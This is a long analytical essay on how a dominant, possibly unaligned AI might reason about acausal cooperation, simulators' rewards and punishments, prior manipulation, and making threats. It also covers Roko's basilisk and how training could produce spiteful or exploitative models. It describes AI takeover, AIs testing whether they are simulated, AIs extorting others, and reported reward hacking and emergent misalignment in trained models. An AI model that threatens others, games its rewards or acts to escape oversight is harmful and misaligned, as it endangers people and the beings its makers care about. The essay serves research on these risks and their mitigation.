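An AI without rivals on Earth decides alone how to use everything in its region. Further resources may soon add little to what it wants, though they might do much more for another agent's values. An AI acting on ECL would use some of them for those other values. For example, an AI that wants statues might leave a few planets for flourishing societies if it thought that many participants in ECL wanted such societies and that some of those participants could build statues.

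The AI can only help distant agents that care what happens in its region. It can't help an agent that only wants to eat ice cream itself, for example. The argument requires the kind of values that Lukas Finnveden describes in *Implications of ECL*. An agent with these values would judge its actions mainly by their impact outside its own region if that impact could be large enough.

The AI would also have to guess what the other participants value. Oesterheld proposes looking for evidence in biological and cultural evolution, which probably shape values elsewhere as they have on Earth. Some broad guesses seem reasonable, such as that many evolved species dislike suffering, though nobody could deduce an unknown civilization's exact tastes this way. The AI could start with favours that take almost no effort, such as making statues by a method that doesn't involve suffering. If many participants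 have values like those of humans, an AI otherwise indifferent to humanity might have a reason to treat humans well.

People who take ECL seriously tend to conclude that designers should make powerful AIs cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not the AIs end up with the goals their designers intended. Finnveden also concludes that if humanity keeps control of the future, someone who wants to promote one set of universe-wide values should worry somewhat less about whether that set or another prevails. The Center on Long-Term Risk states in its *Overview* that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

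### Which agents the AI correlates with

In the example with 10 and 7 units, cooperation is worthwhile only if the AI's correlation with agents that have other goals (r<sub>o</sub>) is at least three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent, of its correlation with agents that share its own (r<sub>s</sub>). Adding more agents to both groups doesn't change this. If r<sub>s</sub> is 10 per cent and r<sub>o</sub> is 5 per cent, the AI should cooperate. If r<sub>o</sub> is 4 per cent, it should produce the 10 units, because cooperating would mostly be evidence that agents sharing its goals were giving up units.

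In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. He doubts that ECL should guide humans and early AIs, and thinks the same probably goes for advanced superintelligences. Values could affect correlation in this way if, for example, an AI that wants to minimise suffering refused any compromise that left suffering unrelieved, and other AIs with that goal refused for the same reason. An AI that wants statues may be willing to give up a few of them. The first AI's decision about whether to compromise would then be good evidence about other AIs that want to minimise suffering, but poor evidence about the one that wants statues.

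Defenders of ECL reply that agents can make the decision at a more abstract level. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, along with resolving to be more inclined to help other value systems. Agents with different goals and options can all consider whether to adopt that resolution, and if they reason similarly, r<sub>o</sub> could be close to r<sub>s</sub>. But agents that share the AI's goals face both the same abstract question and the same specific sacrifices, so they would still tend to correlate with it more. Nobody has a way to measure whether r<sub>o</sub> is nearer to 90 or 10 per cent of r<sub>s</sub>.

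The objection is strongest against favours that require a large sacrifice. If the cooperative option were worth 9.9 units to everyone instead of 7, the AI would lose only 0.1 each time an agent with its goals switched to that option, and r<sub>o</sub> would need to be only about 1 per cent of r<sub>s</sub>. Even an AI that accepted DiGiovanni's view might therefore make small sacrifices for agents with other values while rejecting anything like an equal division of resources.

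The objection also matters less for an AI that cares mostly about its own region and a little about everywhere else. Suppose it can spend resources on a local project worth 1 unit to itself, or on a public good that every agent values at 0.01 units, wherever it is produced. The local projects of other agents are worth nothing to this AI, even if those agents are just like it. It therefore loses nothing when they switch to the public good, and its correlation with them now favours cooperating. With a million other agents, contributing is worthwhile if each is at least about 1 in 10,000 more likely to contribute when this AI does.

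Jim Buhler argues in his 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that a shared decision theory isn't enough to make two agents' decisions correlate. The agents must also process evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, and small differences can break the correlation. For example, a woman called Alice is much more likely to decide after lunch as she would have before lunch than as a random stranger elsewhere in the universe who also believes in ECL would. Similarly, animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor, and less often because they evolved separately towards the same form. A common origin also shapes what agents value. Buhler concludes that the agents whose decisions match Alice's probably either share her values or have values she can't predict, so she should generally pursue her own goals. He says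 the essay puts his views more strongly than he held them.

His argument is about humans, whose decisions can depend on their mood or on who is talking to them. An advanced AI might reason more consistently. If there are only a few good ways to think about decision theory, AIs from unrelated civilizations could arrive at the same one, much as separate animal lineages evolved eyes. Oesterheld also points out that an agent can follow EDT whatever its values. Buhler's point about predicting values is harder to answer for someone deciding today than for an AI that could spend centuries on the question. Such an AI could start from the broad guess that most participants prefer more resources and more opportunities to trade.

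Even very capable AIs might disagree about how strongly their decisions correlate. Before an AI decides, it can estimate what a distant agent would do if it cooperated and what that agent would do if it defected. Once it has decided, only one of these estimates is about something that happened. The AI can't check what would have followed from the choice it didn't make, whereas mathematicians who disagree about an unproven theorem may eventually find a proof. AIs could therefore agree about all of mathematics and physics but use different rules of thumb to estimate correlations.

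Suppose an AI on Earth is considering a commitment that it hopes a distant AI will match. Its rules of thumb suggest that the other AI would respond badly, so it does nothing. The distant AI uses different rules of thumb and expects that it would have matched the commitment. Both lose the gains from cooperating, and later events can't show either one that its prediction was wrong. AIs that could communicate might compare their estimates or experiment with occasional cooperation, but agents in unreachable regions can do neither. They may still converge if a small set of methods is best for predicting how other minds reason. It seems safe to expect them to agree that an exact copy of an AI will make the same choice as the original, but much less safe to expect them to agree that an alien AI with different goals will.

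## Pressure from the possibility of being simulated

A simulator can put pressure on an AI without the correlations that evidential cooperation requires. The simulator has causal power over the AI it runs, so the pressure works even on an AI that follows CDT. The AI only has to be unsure whether it is in a simulation or in *base reality*, a world that nobody is simulating.

### The share of minds in simulations

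The usual reason for taking this possibility seriously is the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which a technologically mature civilization recreates people like those who lived before it matured. Let f be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach maturity, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that a mature civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as one original history, the fraction of all such people who live in simulations is

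f × N / (f × N + 1)

If one civilization in a hundred matures and each of those runs 1,000 simulations, there are ten simulated histories for every real one, so about 91 per cent of histories are simulated. Mature civilizations might have enough computing power to run far more. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, though he doesn't claim to know which: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature civilizations run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

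The argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer as well as in a brain. It also assumes that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should set their probability of being simulated equal to the fraction of people who are. In an infinite universe, that fraction is unclear, because there may be infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones.

A dominant AI can easily accept the first assumption, since it already runs on computers. But it needs to estimate a different fraction, the share of AIs in simulations among all those that seem to have just taken over a planet. A civilization curious about its ancestors might end its simulations before any AI takes over, while one studying how such AIs behave might simulate that moment millions of times and little else.

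### The price of compliance

Suppose a simulator wants the AI to leave humanity alone. In base reality this would cost the AI 0.001 of its resources. In a simulation it costs nothing, assuming the AI places no value on simulated resources, and the simulator rewards it with R in the simulator's own universe. R is measured in the same units, so a reward of 1 is worth as much as everything the AI would control in base reality. If p is the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, compliance pays when

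p × R > (1 − p) × 0.001

At a probability of 1 per cent, R has to exceed 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01, which is 0.099.

| Chance of being in the simulation | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.01% | 9.999 |

In the last row, the simulator would need ten times the AI's resources to make a worthwhile offer.

An AI might lose far less than a thousandth of the resources it could reach by leaving humanity alone. David Matolcsi (2024) makes the fullest case for using simulations in this way, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thinks the main loss could come from delay, because an AI that keeps Earth habitable can't turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year.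 Allowing for aliens who might claim some of the rest, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources. If the probability that the AI is in a simulation is 1 per cent, a reward of about a millionth of those resources is enough to make up for the loss. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments that a year's delay also gives another hostile AI, or an asteroid, more time to end the AI's control. An AI that already has no rivals on Earth has less reason to worry about that.

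### What the AI values

Some AIs care only about what happens in base reality. Simulated statues are worthless to an AI that wants real ones, but a simulator in base reality can reward it by building real statues, so the threshold is still 0.099. Because of that reward, the AI's choice matters even if it is in a simulation, so it can't just assume that it is in base reality. That assumption would be sound if simulators could give rewards only inside the simulation, because then nothing the AI did there would matter to it.

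An AI that wants only to survive, or to keep its reward signal high, is much easier to influence, because a simulator can satisfy it with a single server. Losing a thousandth of its resources in base reality would hardly affect it. Suppose the loss raises its risk of destruction there by one in a million. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being in a simulation, it should comply when that raises its chance of surviving the simulation by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point.

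Matolcsi would ask more of an AI like this. His simulators would give it at most a 25 per cent chance of survival if it harmed humans needlessly and 50 per cent if it left them free on Earth. They would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values and protected the old AI. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of being in the simulation, it does better by handing over power than by leaving humans free on Earth, provided the handover adds less than about half a percentage point to its risk of destruction in base reality.

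An AI might also care about the people around it whether or not they are simulated. According to an abstract in Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, if most copies of an altruistic agent live in short simulations, its good deeds in the short run happen many times over, while its plans for the distant future mostly have no effect. By this reasoning, an AI that wanted to reduce suffering everywhere might treat the people around it well even if no simulator ever rewarded it.

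Replacing the reward with a punishment doesn't change a CDT agent's threshold. If the AI loses H by refusing in a simulation, it complies when H exceeds 0.099. Punishment seems to take fewer resources, because the simulator has to reward every AI that complies but needs to punish only those that refuse. However, punishment wouldn't work on an AI with a firm policy of refusing threats, which could still accept a reward.

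It isn't always clear whether a simulator is making a threat or offering a trade. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, argued in the comments on Matolcsi's essay that some AIs would see the whole plan as a threat. An AI that cares about the typical experience of its copies is worse off when somebody creates thousands more and switches off the ones that refuse. Matolcsi answers that every simulated AI should end up better off for having existed, and he generally offers a server even to those that don't cooperate. The 25 per cent chance of survival in his proposal fits this principle less well.

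### From deterrence to trade

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who wrote about it on the SL4 message board in 2007. Nelson proposed that humans deter a rogue AI by promising that, if they ever built a friendly AI, they would use it to simulate rogue ones. A rogue AI that knew of the promise couldn't rule out that it was in one of those simulations.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later discussed a similar effect under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation has a reason to behave as it expects the simulators to want, whether or not anyone has made it a promise. This can restrain the AI even if no simulator exists.

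Matolcsi's version is closer to a trade. Suppose humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle much of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over in a simulation, they watch whether it prevents the creation of other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans otherwise free, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them. If it does all three, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, it gets a server at best.

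An AI in base reality gives up one planet by complying, but it can still settle the rest of the universe. The bargain is worthwhile if the probability of being in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the AI complies, real humans survive because of a reward that nobody in their world could provide.

The bargain would do little to prevent violence during the takeover itself. Matolcsi proposes reducing the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI if violence slightly improved its chance of winning a universe. Some AIs may also have goals that the simulators find abhorrent, in which case the two sides would have to negotiate a substitute that both could accept.

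Matolcsi wrote the essay partly so that a future AI would find it and have some evidence that humans intended to give something in return. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) also addresses AI systems directly and offers them practical reasons not to exterminate humanity.

Because the simulated AI can follow CDT, the acausal part of the bargain shifts to the simulators. If they follow CDT too, they have no obvious reason to deliver the promised reward. By the time they run the simulations, they have already survived, and the reward can't cause an AI in another world to spare anyone. They would need to value keeping the promise for its own sake, have bound themselves in advance, or follow a theory such as EDT or FDT.

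Wei Dai, who first proposed an updateless decision theory, doubted in a comment that people today could bind their descendants. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi agreed that nobody can make the promise binding, but thought an adult might well honour a solemn childhood vow to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune. Another commenter suggested that an AI unsure whether the humans would keep their promise might assign a 50% probability to it. That would roughly double the reward needed, which matters little if sparing Earth takes few resources.

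### Whether the survivors could pay

Running more simulations makes it more likely that an AI is in one, but it also divides the payment into smaller shares. Suppose humans keep control in a fraction w of otherwise similar worlds. In each of these, they spend a share b of their resources on rewards for n simulated AIs, so each AI receives b/n. In the remaining worlds, compliance costs a real AI c. There are w × n simulated AIs for every 1 − w real ones, so compliance pays if

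w × n × (b / n) > (1 − w) × c

The n cancels, which leaves w × b > (1 − w) × c. If humans keep control in 1 per cent of worlds and c is 0.001, they have to spend more than 9.9 per cent of their resources, however many simulations they run.

Soares also argued, in words, that the number of simulations makes no difference. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximises expected value. He still wanted to run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less consistently or care mainly about survival. For an AI that wants only to survive, n doesn't cancel, because giving one copy a server doesn't make another copy's server less valuable to the AI.

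The bargain with a resource-hungry AI therefore depends on w and b. Soares thought w might be tiny. The outcome may already be almost fixed, so a person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success may just be unsure which outcome it is. That estimate doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If survival requires 75 quantum events with even odds to all go well, humanity survives in only 2^−75 of the branches, or about 1 in 4 × 10^22. Soares calculated that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers even if they spent everything they had.

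Matolcsi replied that the calculation could start earlier than the present, since civilizations that diverged from this one 200 years ago could also make the offer, as long as they resembled it closely enough to think of the idea. Soares granted that civilizations that branched off earlier are much more likely to survive, because over decades chance events change which people are born. But he argued that survivors from an earlier branch would have far more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about this one in particular.

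The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was more optimistic. He guessed that evolved species control about half of all resources, and that many of them would give up a moderate amount to rescue others. Even if they controlled only a thousandth of all resources, and sparing Earth took a hundred-millionth of the total, they would have to give up only about one part in 100,000 of what they had. His figure differs from Soares's almost entirely because the two count different worlds as potential rescuers.

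Soares withdrew one objection. He had argued that survivors couldn't know which AIs had arisen in the lost worlds, so they would waste most of the resources they offered on AIs that never existed. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he accepted that this doesn't matter if the AIs can't tell whether they are real or invented, and if the invented ones have the same mix of goals as the real ones. Accepting the deal then gives such AIs more resources overall. He also accepted that simulators could look for a real species nearby that was about to lose control of its AI.

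Soares thought aliens near enough to meet the AI wouldn't need to simulate it. If they wanted to rescue the species that built it, they could introduce themselves, buy the species from the AI for one star, and give it another for its own use. An AI that expected such buyers would keep its makers alive, or at least keep a record of them. Soares expected the results to be strange, since some buyers might want humans for their own purposes.

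Habryka added that such a bargain only moves resources between worlds. Humans give up planets in worlds where they win to get one in a world where they lose, and at ten planets for one they end up with fewer in total. That is good for someone who mainly wants to keep present people alive, but bad for someone who wants as much value as possible across all worlds.

### Influence through the prior

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that distant agents could influence a reasoner without offering it anything. His argument uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the starting weight.

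Suppose one program describes the physics of the AI's universe and the location of the AI's sensors. Another describes a different universe with very simple laws, in which a civilization has evolved and controls an easily located stream of data. If this civilization wants to influence the AI, it can make the stream match what the AI observes. Both programs then fit the evidence equally well. If the second is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the first. The civilization can alter the stream at a crucial moment so that the AI predicts, for example, that disaster will follow unless it gives up its resources.

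The second program might be shorter because the civilization can choose where to put its data. The AI's sensors are in an arbitrary place in a large universe, and describing that place takes many bits. The civilization can pick a location that is easy to describe, and it can imitate only the observations of reasoners whose decisions matter to it.

Like the simulation argument, this suggests that the AI's observations may come from somebody else's computation. The influence works through the AI's beliefs, leading it to make a bad prediction without receiving any threat, so a policy of refusing threats offers no protection.

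Real AIs can't use Solomonoff induction, which requires unlimited computing time. A practical method that favoured fast programs would give little weight to one that had to simulate a whole universe before producing its first prediction. The civilization would also have to guess how the AI measures the length of a program, because a program that is short in one language can be longer in another. Christiano's argument is therefore most worrying for an AI designed to approximate Solomonoff induction closely, and much less so for one that learned to predict another way.

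### Simulators who want different things

An AI facing purely acausal threats has almost no evidence about which of many opposing demands carries the most weight. It has slightly more evidence about any simulators, because they presumably had a reason to simulate the world it sees. Matolcsi thinks an AI that finds itself on Earth just after taking over should consider descendants of a similar human civilization one of the most obvious candidates for its simulators. But AIs that had wiped out their makers might also want to study their own origins. Turchin raises the possibility that the simulators are aliens trying to work out why civilizations never seem to meet.

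Simulators that ask for nothing have no effect on the comparison, because the AI neither gains nor loses anything by complying in their simulations. Suppose the AI gives a 1 per cent probability to a simulator that will reward compliance, 49 per cent to simulators that don't care what it does, and 50 per cent to base reality. The reward needed is 0.5 × 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.05. This is lower than the original 0.099 because the AI is now less likely to be in base reality, where it would lose something by complying.

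Simulators that reward the opposite behaviour matter much more, because the AI complies only if simulators that reward sparing humanity are clearly more likely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a simulator that gives a reward of 0.5 for sparing humanity and a 0.9 per cent chance of one that gives the same reward for not sparing it. The net expected gain from sparing humanity is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005. This is less than the expected loss in base reality, about 0.00098, so the AI ignores both simulators. If the chance of the opposing simulator falls to 0.5 per cent, the net expected gain rises to 0.0025 and the AI complies.

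In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, Lucius Bushnaq suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations of young AIs, so that its earlier self would think it was probably in one of those. If humans win in 1 per cent of worlds and run 10,000 simulations in each, an AI that wins in the other 99 per cent could reduce the human share to about 1 per cent by also running 10,000 in each. But if nothing in these extra simulations depended on how the young AI behaved, it could ignore them, as it could those of any other indifferent simulator. The victorious AI would have to reward young AIs for refusing the humans' offer, as Matolcsi pointed out in reply, and it would have to offer more than the humans did. An AI that would keep only one more planet by refusing has no reason to offer more than a planet for a refusal, whereas some humans would give many planets to save an Earth.

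Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) groups the powerful parties together as the "cosmic host", the agent or group of agents whose preferences or agreements prevail on the largest scale. The host might include simulators, advanced aliens and distant AIs. Bostrom argues that humans have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms. If simulators had agreed on such norms, an AI would face one set of demands instead of many.

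The AI would still have to work out what those demands were, and the host might not favour humanity. Bostrom warns against insisting that human norms must prevail whatever the consequences. An AI that reasoned carefully about its simulators might conclude that they wanted it to protect humans, wanted it to protect all minds equally, or had no interest in Earth.

### Ignoring simulators and testing for them

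Matolcsi concedes that an AI might reject such arguments and refuse to give up a visible planet for a reward from someone it can't see. He guesses that a mind so resistant to abstract reasoning would struggle to take over the world, but he admits that some people are shrewd about politics and would never take a simulation argument seriously. Designers might also produce this attitude deliberately by discouraging the AI from thinking about simulators.

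For a CDT agent, a policy of ignoring simulators is a mistake whenever the probability of being simulated and the reward together pass the threshold. The policy also gives simulators who want to encourage good behaviour with rewards no reason to offer any. It makes more sense against simulators who punish, provided they check for it before they decide whom to simulate. It also prevents a tiny probability of an enormous reward from swaying the AI.

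An AI that takes simulators seriously has a reason to find out whether it is in a simulation. Suppose R is 0.5 and the probability of being in a simulation is 1 per cent. If the AI complies without checking, it expects to gain 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.004. If it could check first and comply only in the simulation, it would expect to gain 0.005. Matolcsi's simulators therefore refuse to reward an AI that investigates before binding itself, which makes complying without checking the better choice.

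The AI also has to commit itself to complying before it learns more. Once it has settled thousands of galaxies, it will find it hard to believe that anyone would simulate so much. If R is 0.5, it would stop complying when it put the probability of being simulated below about 0.2 per cent. A CDT agent would accept the restriction on its later self, because rewriting its code now causes the simulators, if they exist, to reward it. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed to make the change reliable, provided it didn't first become much more intelligent or better informed.

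All of this requires a simulation good enough to fool the AI. Matolcsi thinks a young AI would find it very hard to rule one out, since it can't know what physics or computing power exists outside it. As a last resort, the simulators could let life evolve on a real planet and surround it with fake stars. They could also tamper with the AI's sensors, or even its thoughts. Another commenter argued that an ideal reasoner would notice tiny differences between a very good simulation and the real thing. Soares agreed that a mature superintelligence would be hard to fool without heavy interference in its thinking, and thought such interference might itself start to look like a threat.

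For moral reasons, Matolcsi would never create a mind that could not end up glad to exist. A permanently miserable AI could therefore infer that simulators like him hadn't made it, and that it would lose nothing from them by killing everyone. He accepts this gap in the scheme rather than simulate miserable AIs to close it.

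## A dominant AI as the one making threats

An AI in control of Earth could also make threats. Suppose it wants statues everywhere and believes that a civilization it can never reach cares about suffering throughout the universe. It could adopt a policy of creating suffering in its own region unless that civilization builds statues.

### What dominance adds

The AI could threaten to destroy or create things that distant agents care about. It could kill the people and animals on Earth or keep them alive in misery. It could also run huge numbers of digital minds in pain, both on Earth and in any galaxy it settled. In return, it could gain only changes in the target's region, so an AI that cares only about its own region would have nothing to demand. If the AI is in a simulation, it could also try to threaten the simulator by filling the simulation with suffering, but the simulator could switch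 the simulation off.

An AI with no rivals on Earth has less to lose by carrying out a threat. If an AI gains 10 when the target concedes and loses 1 when it has to carry out the threat, the threat is worth making when the chance of concession is above 9 per cent. If half of that loss was the risk that a local rival would retaliate or take advantage of the wasted resources, an AI without rivals needs a chance of only about 5 per cent.

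Dominance doesn't help the AI find out whether the target has conceded, because the AI can still judge this only from its model of the target. If the model is poor, the AI will punish some targets that conceded and spare some that refused.

### Instrumental and spiteful motives

An AI with purely instrumental motives makes threats only while it expects concessions, and it sees the harm itself as a drawback. A *spiteful* agent wants the harm for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it, in which case it is vengeful.

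Suppose a vengeful AI values punishing a refusal at s, so that it loses 1 − s instead of 1 by carrying out the threat. If s is 0.8, the threat is worth making when the chance of concession is above about 2 per cent. If s is more than 1, the AI gains by punishing refusals. The threat is then worthwhile even if nobody ever concedes, so a target's policy of refusing would not deter it. Such an AI does not need to be updateless to follow through, since it would punish a refusal even if it followed CDT.

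An AI that enjoys harming everyone is bad at extortion. Its targets expect it to harm them whether or not they build the statues it demands, so they have no reason to build them. But the AI has a reason to cause harm even if no target refuses.

In its 2023 report, the Center on Long-Term Risk was concerned about spite partly because it would make AIs more willing to fight each other. That risk matters less if one AI dominates, but the AI might still want to cause harm. The group's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers motives for creating suffering outside conflict, and puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

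### How training could produce spite

Standard models of evolution in games rule out spite because selection favours the highest payoff, and a spiteful act lowers the actor's own. In 2003, Morgan and Steiglitz proposed a model in which selection depends on how each player does compared with the opponents it meets. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a version in which a player's score is its own payoff minus β times its opponent's, where β runs from 0 to 1 and measures the degree of spite. An act that lowers the player's payoff by 1 and the opponent's by 3 changes the score by 3β − 1, so it raises the score when β is above one-third.

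Developers can create the same pressure by rewarding AI systems for their rank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a hypothetical tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score without being detected or losing anything themselves. Players have a reason to do this only if they want a high rank rather than just a high score.

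The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests other ways that spite could arise. It could be useful as a commitment device, because opponents give way to an agent that doesn't mind a damaging fight. A model could learn it by imitating vengeful people. It could also develop out of ordinary deterrence. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout training because each would punish the other forever for a single defection. Neither ever carries out the punishment, so training never makes it less harsh.

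Experiments on trained agents have found many cases of exploitation but much less clear evidence of spite. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against an opponent that adapts to whoever it faces learned to extort it and took a larger share of the reward, while agents trained with a varied mix of opponents learned to cooperate. The extortion was a means of getting reward, and the agents could learn it because their opponent responded. A dominant AI would get no such feedback from a distant target.

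Language models show a similar pattern. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) in multiplayer games made models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial systems. Models trained with a different algorithm, Advantage Alignment, learned to cooperate without being easy to exploit. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner. The model learned to defect and also became more selfish in other tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. But selfishness alone doesn't lead an agent to give something up to hurt someone else.

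Two studies report behavior closer to spite. In an exchange from *neuralFOMO* (2025), the model Qwen-3-30B begins by cooperating, then gives up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent makes an aggressive move. This is a single illustrative transcript, and the model may have been retaliating. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. *Outraged AI* concludes that the models gave emotion priority over their own losses when they enforced fairness. People also accept losses to punish unfairness, and the habit can be useful, but an AI that wanted such punishment for its own sake would be vengeful.

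Researchers have also deliberately produced antisocial models. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) induced the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) by training on a narrow set of examples. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) amplified features associated with these traits inside Llama-3.3-70B and found that exploitation and deception could be separated. These experiments show that current models can take on such traits, but not that ordinary training would produce them. The traits share a core of callous self-interest, which fits an AI that makes threats for gain better than one that makes them out of spite.

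Harmful traits can also appear when nobody intends them. In work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they became malicious in unrelated conversations, giving misaligned answers in up to half of cases. This doesn't happen reliably. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks that they could cheat on. The models learned to cheat, and also cheated in quite different tasks, but they did not become egregiously misaligned. The paper also describes a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models cheated consistently but became broadly misaligned only some of the time.

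A more direct test would be to train a model on zero-sum games, then see whether it becomes spiteful elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says the group had investigated this but not yet published its work. For now, it is reasonable to think that competitive training can make AI systems exploitative, but whether it makes them want to hurt anyone is an open question.

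### Roko's basilisk

The best-known imagined case of a dominant AI making threats is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would lead people to give more, making such an AI more likely to exist. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko meant this as an objection to building an AI that pursued humanity's idealised values. He thought such an AI might punish people this way because it would want to exist as early as possible.

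The argument treats the person and the AI as two agents separated in time. Alice, the person, lives first and can predict how Bob, the AI, will behave. If Bob will harm everyone who failed to help create him, and Alice knows this, the threat influences her before he exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's users believed the argument, though the users had generally rejected it.

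The most common reply is that the AI gains nothing by punishing people after the fact. Whether this is true depends on the AI's decision theory, as with threats between distant regions. It is true for an AI that follows CDT, and for an EDT agent that already knows who helped, but not necessarily for an updateless one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most challenges to the standard view of the prisoner's dilemma also challenge this reply. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes another exception. An AI has a causal reason to carry out the threat if it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the simulator will punish it for being lenient. But the AI would need some evidence that simulators want the threat carried out and not the opposite.

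Another reply is that the target can ignore the threat, since an AI has no reason to threaten people who never give in. Whether this works depends on the target's decision theory, but differently than for threats between unreachable regions. A person alive today can causally affect a future AI, so someone who follows CDT and expected to be punished would have a reason to comply. Refusing as a matter of policy requires FDT or something like it, and Schwarz calls FDT's advice in blackmail cases "insane".

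Other replies don't depend on which decision theory is correct. Nobody can inspect the code of an AI that doesn't exist, so nobody can tell whether it would carry out the threat or only benefit from people's belief that it would. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. Different possible future AIs might also make conflicting demands. One might punish people for failing to help it, and another might punish them for helping its competitor. As with distant threateners, nobody has good evidence about which demand matters most.

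*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* accepts that most LessWrong users reject the argument, but finds their reasons inconclusive. The first two replies do have gaps. But the threat works only if the AI would actually punish people, the target can predict this well enough and doesn't refuse on principle to give in, and no rival demand outweighs the threat. It is very unlikely that all of these conditions hold for anyone alive today.

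### Why it matters who makes the threat

The basilisk could hurt people even if the argument for it is wrong, because an AI that mistakenly thought it should punish people would still punish them. The same is true of threats against distant agents. If the AI creates a billion suffering minds because a civilization it will never meet has refused to build statues, those minds suffer whether or not the civilization thought about the threat.

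People who doubt that acausal threats work can tell a threatened AI to ignore them and expect to lose little. But if the AI is the one making threats, their doubts are no comfort unless the AI shares them. Suppose it commits itself to threatening ten civilizations and predicts their responses accurately. It carries out five threats if half of the civilizations concede, but all ten if the sceptics are right and none do.

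Designers also directly affect how willing their own AI is to threaten others, whereas they can't stop an alien AI from making threats. Someone who follows CDT and cares about the beings in the AI's region therefore has an ordinary reason to prevent their own AI from making threats. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has a further reason.

The harm from carrying out a threat depends on what the target values. If the target only wants statues, the AI might threaten to smash statues of its own, which would hurt nobody. The worst threats are against agents that care about suffering, because the AI would carry them out by causing suffering. Much of that suffering might be in digital minds, though philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to risks of suffering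 on a cosmic scale, notes that an AI could cause such suffering purely as a means to its goals.

### Making an AI unwilling to threaten

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could prevent spite by changing how they train AI systems. They could select models for how well they do in absolute terms rather than for how far they beat others, and replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They could also remove vengeful examples from the data, search for situations that provoke a model into conflict, and penalise it for spiteful responses. However, developers may sometimes want an AI to punish others to deter bad behaviour, and they don't yet have a good test for telling such punishment apart from spite.

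In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, such as "be malicious", to the training examples and leave it out when they use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, the model is less likely to become malicious in general. Work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page shows that this can reduce broad misalignment, but that similar instructions can still bring out the trait later.

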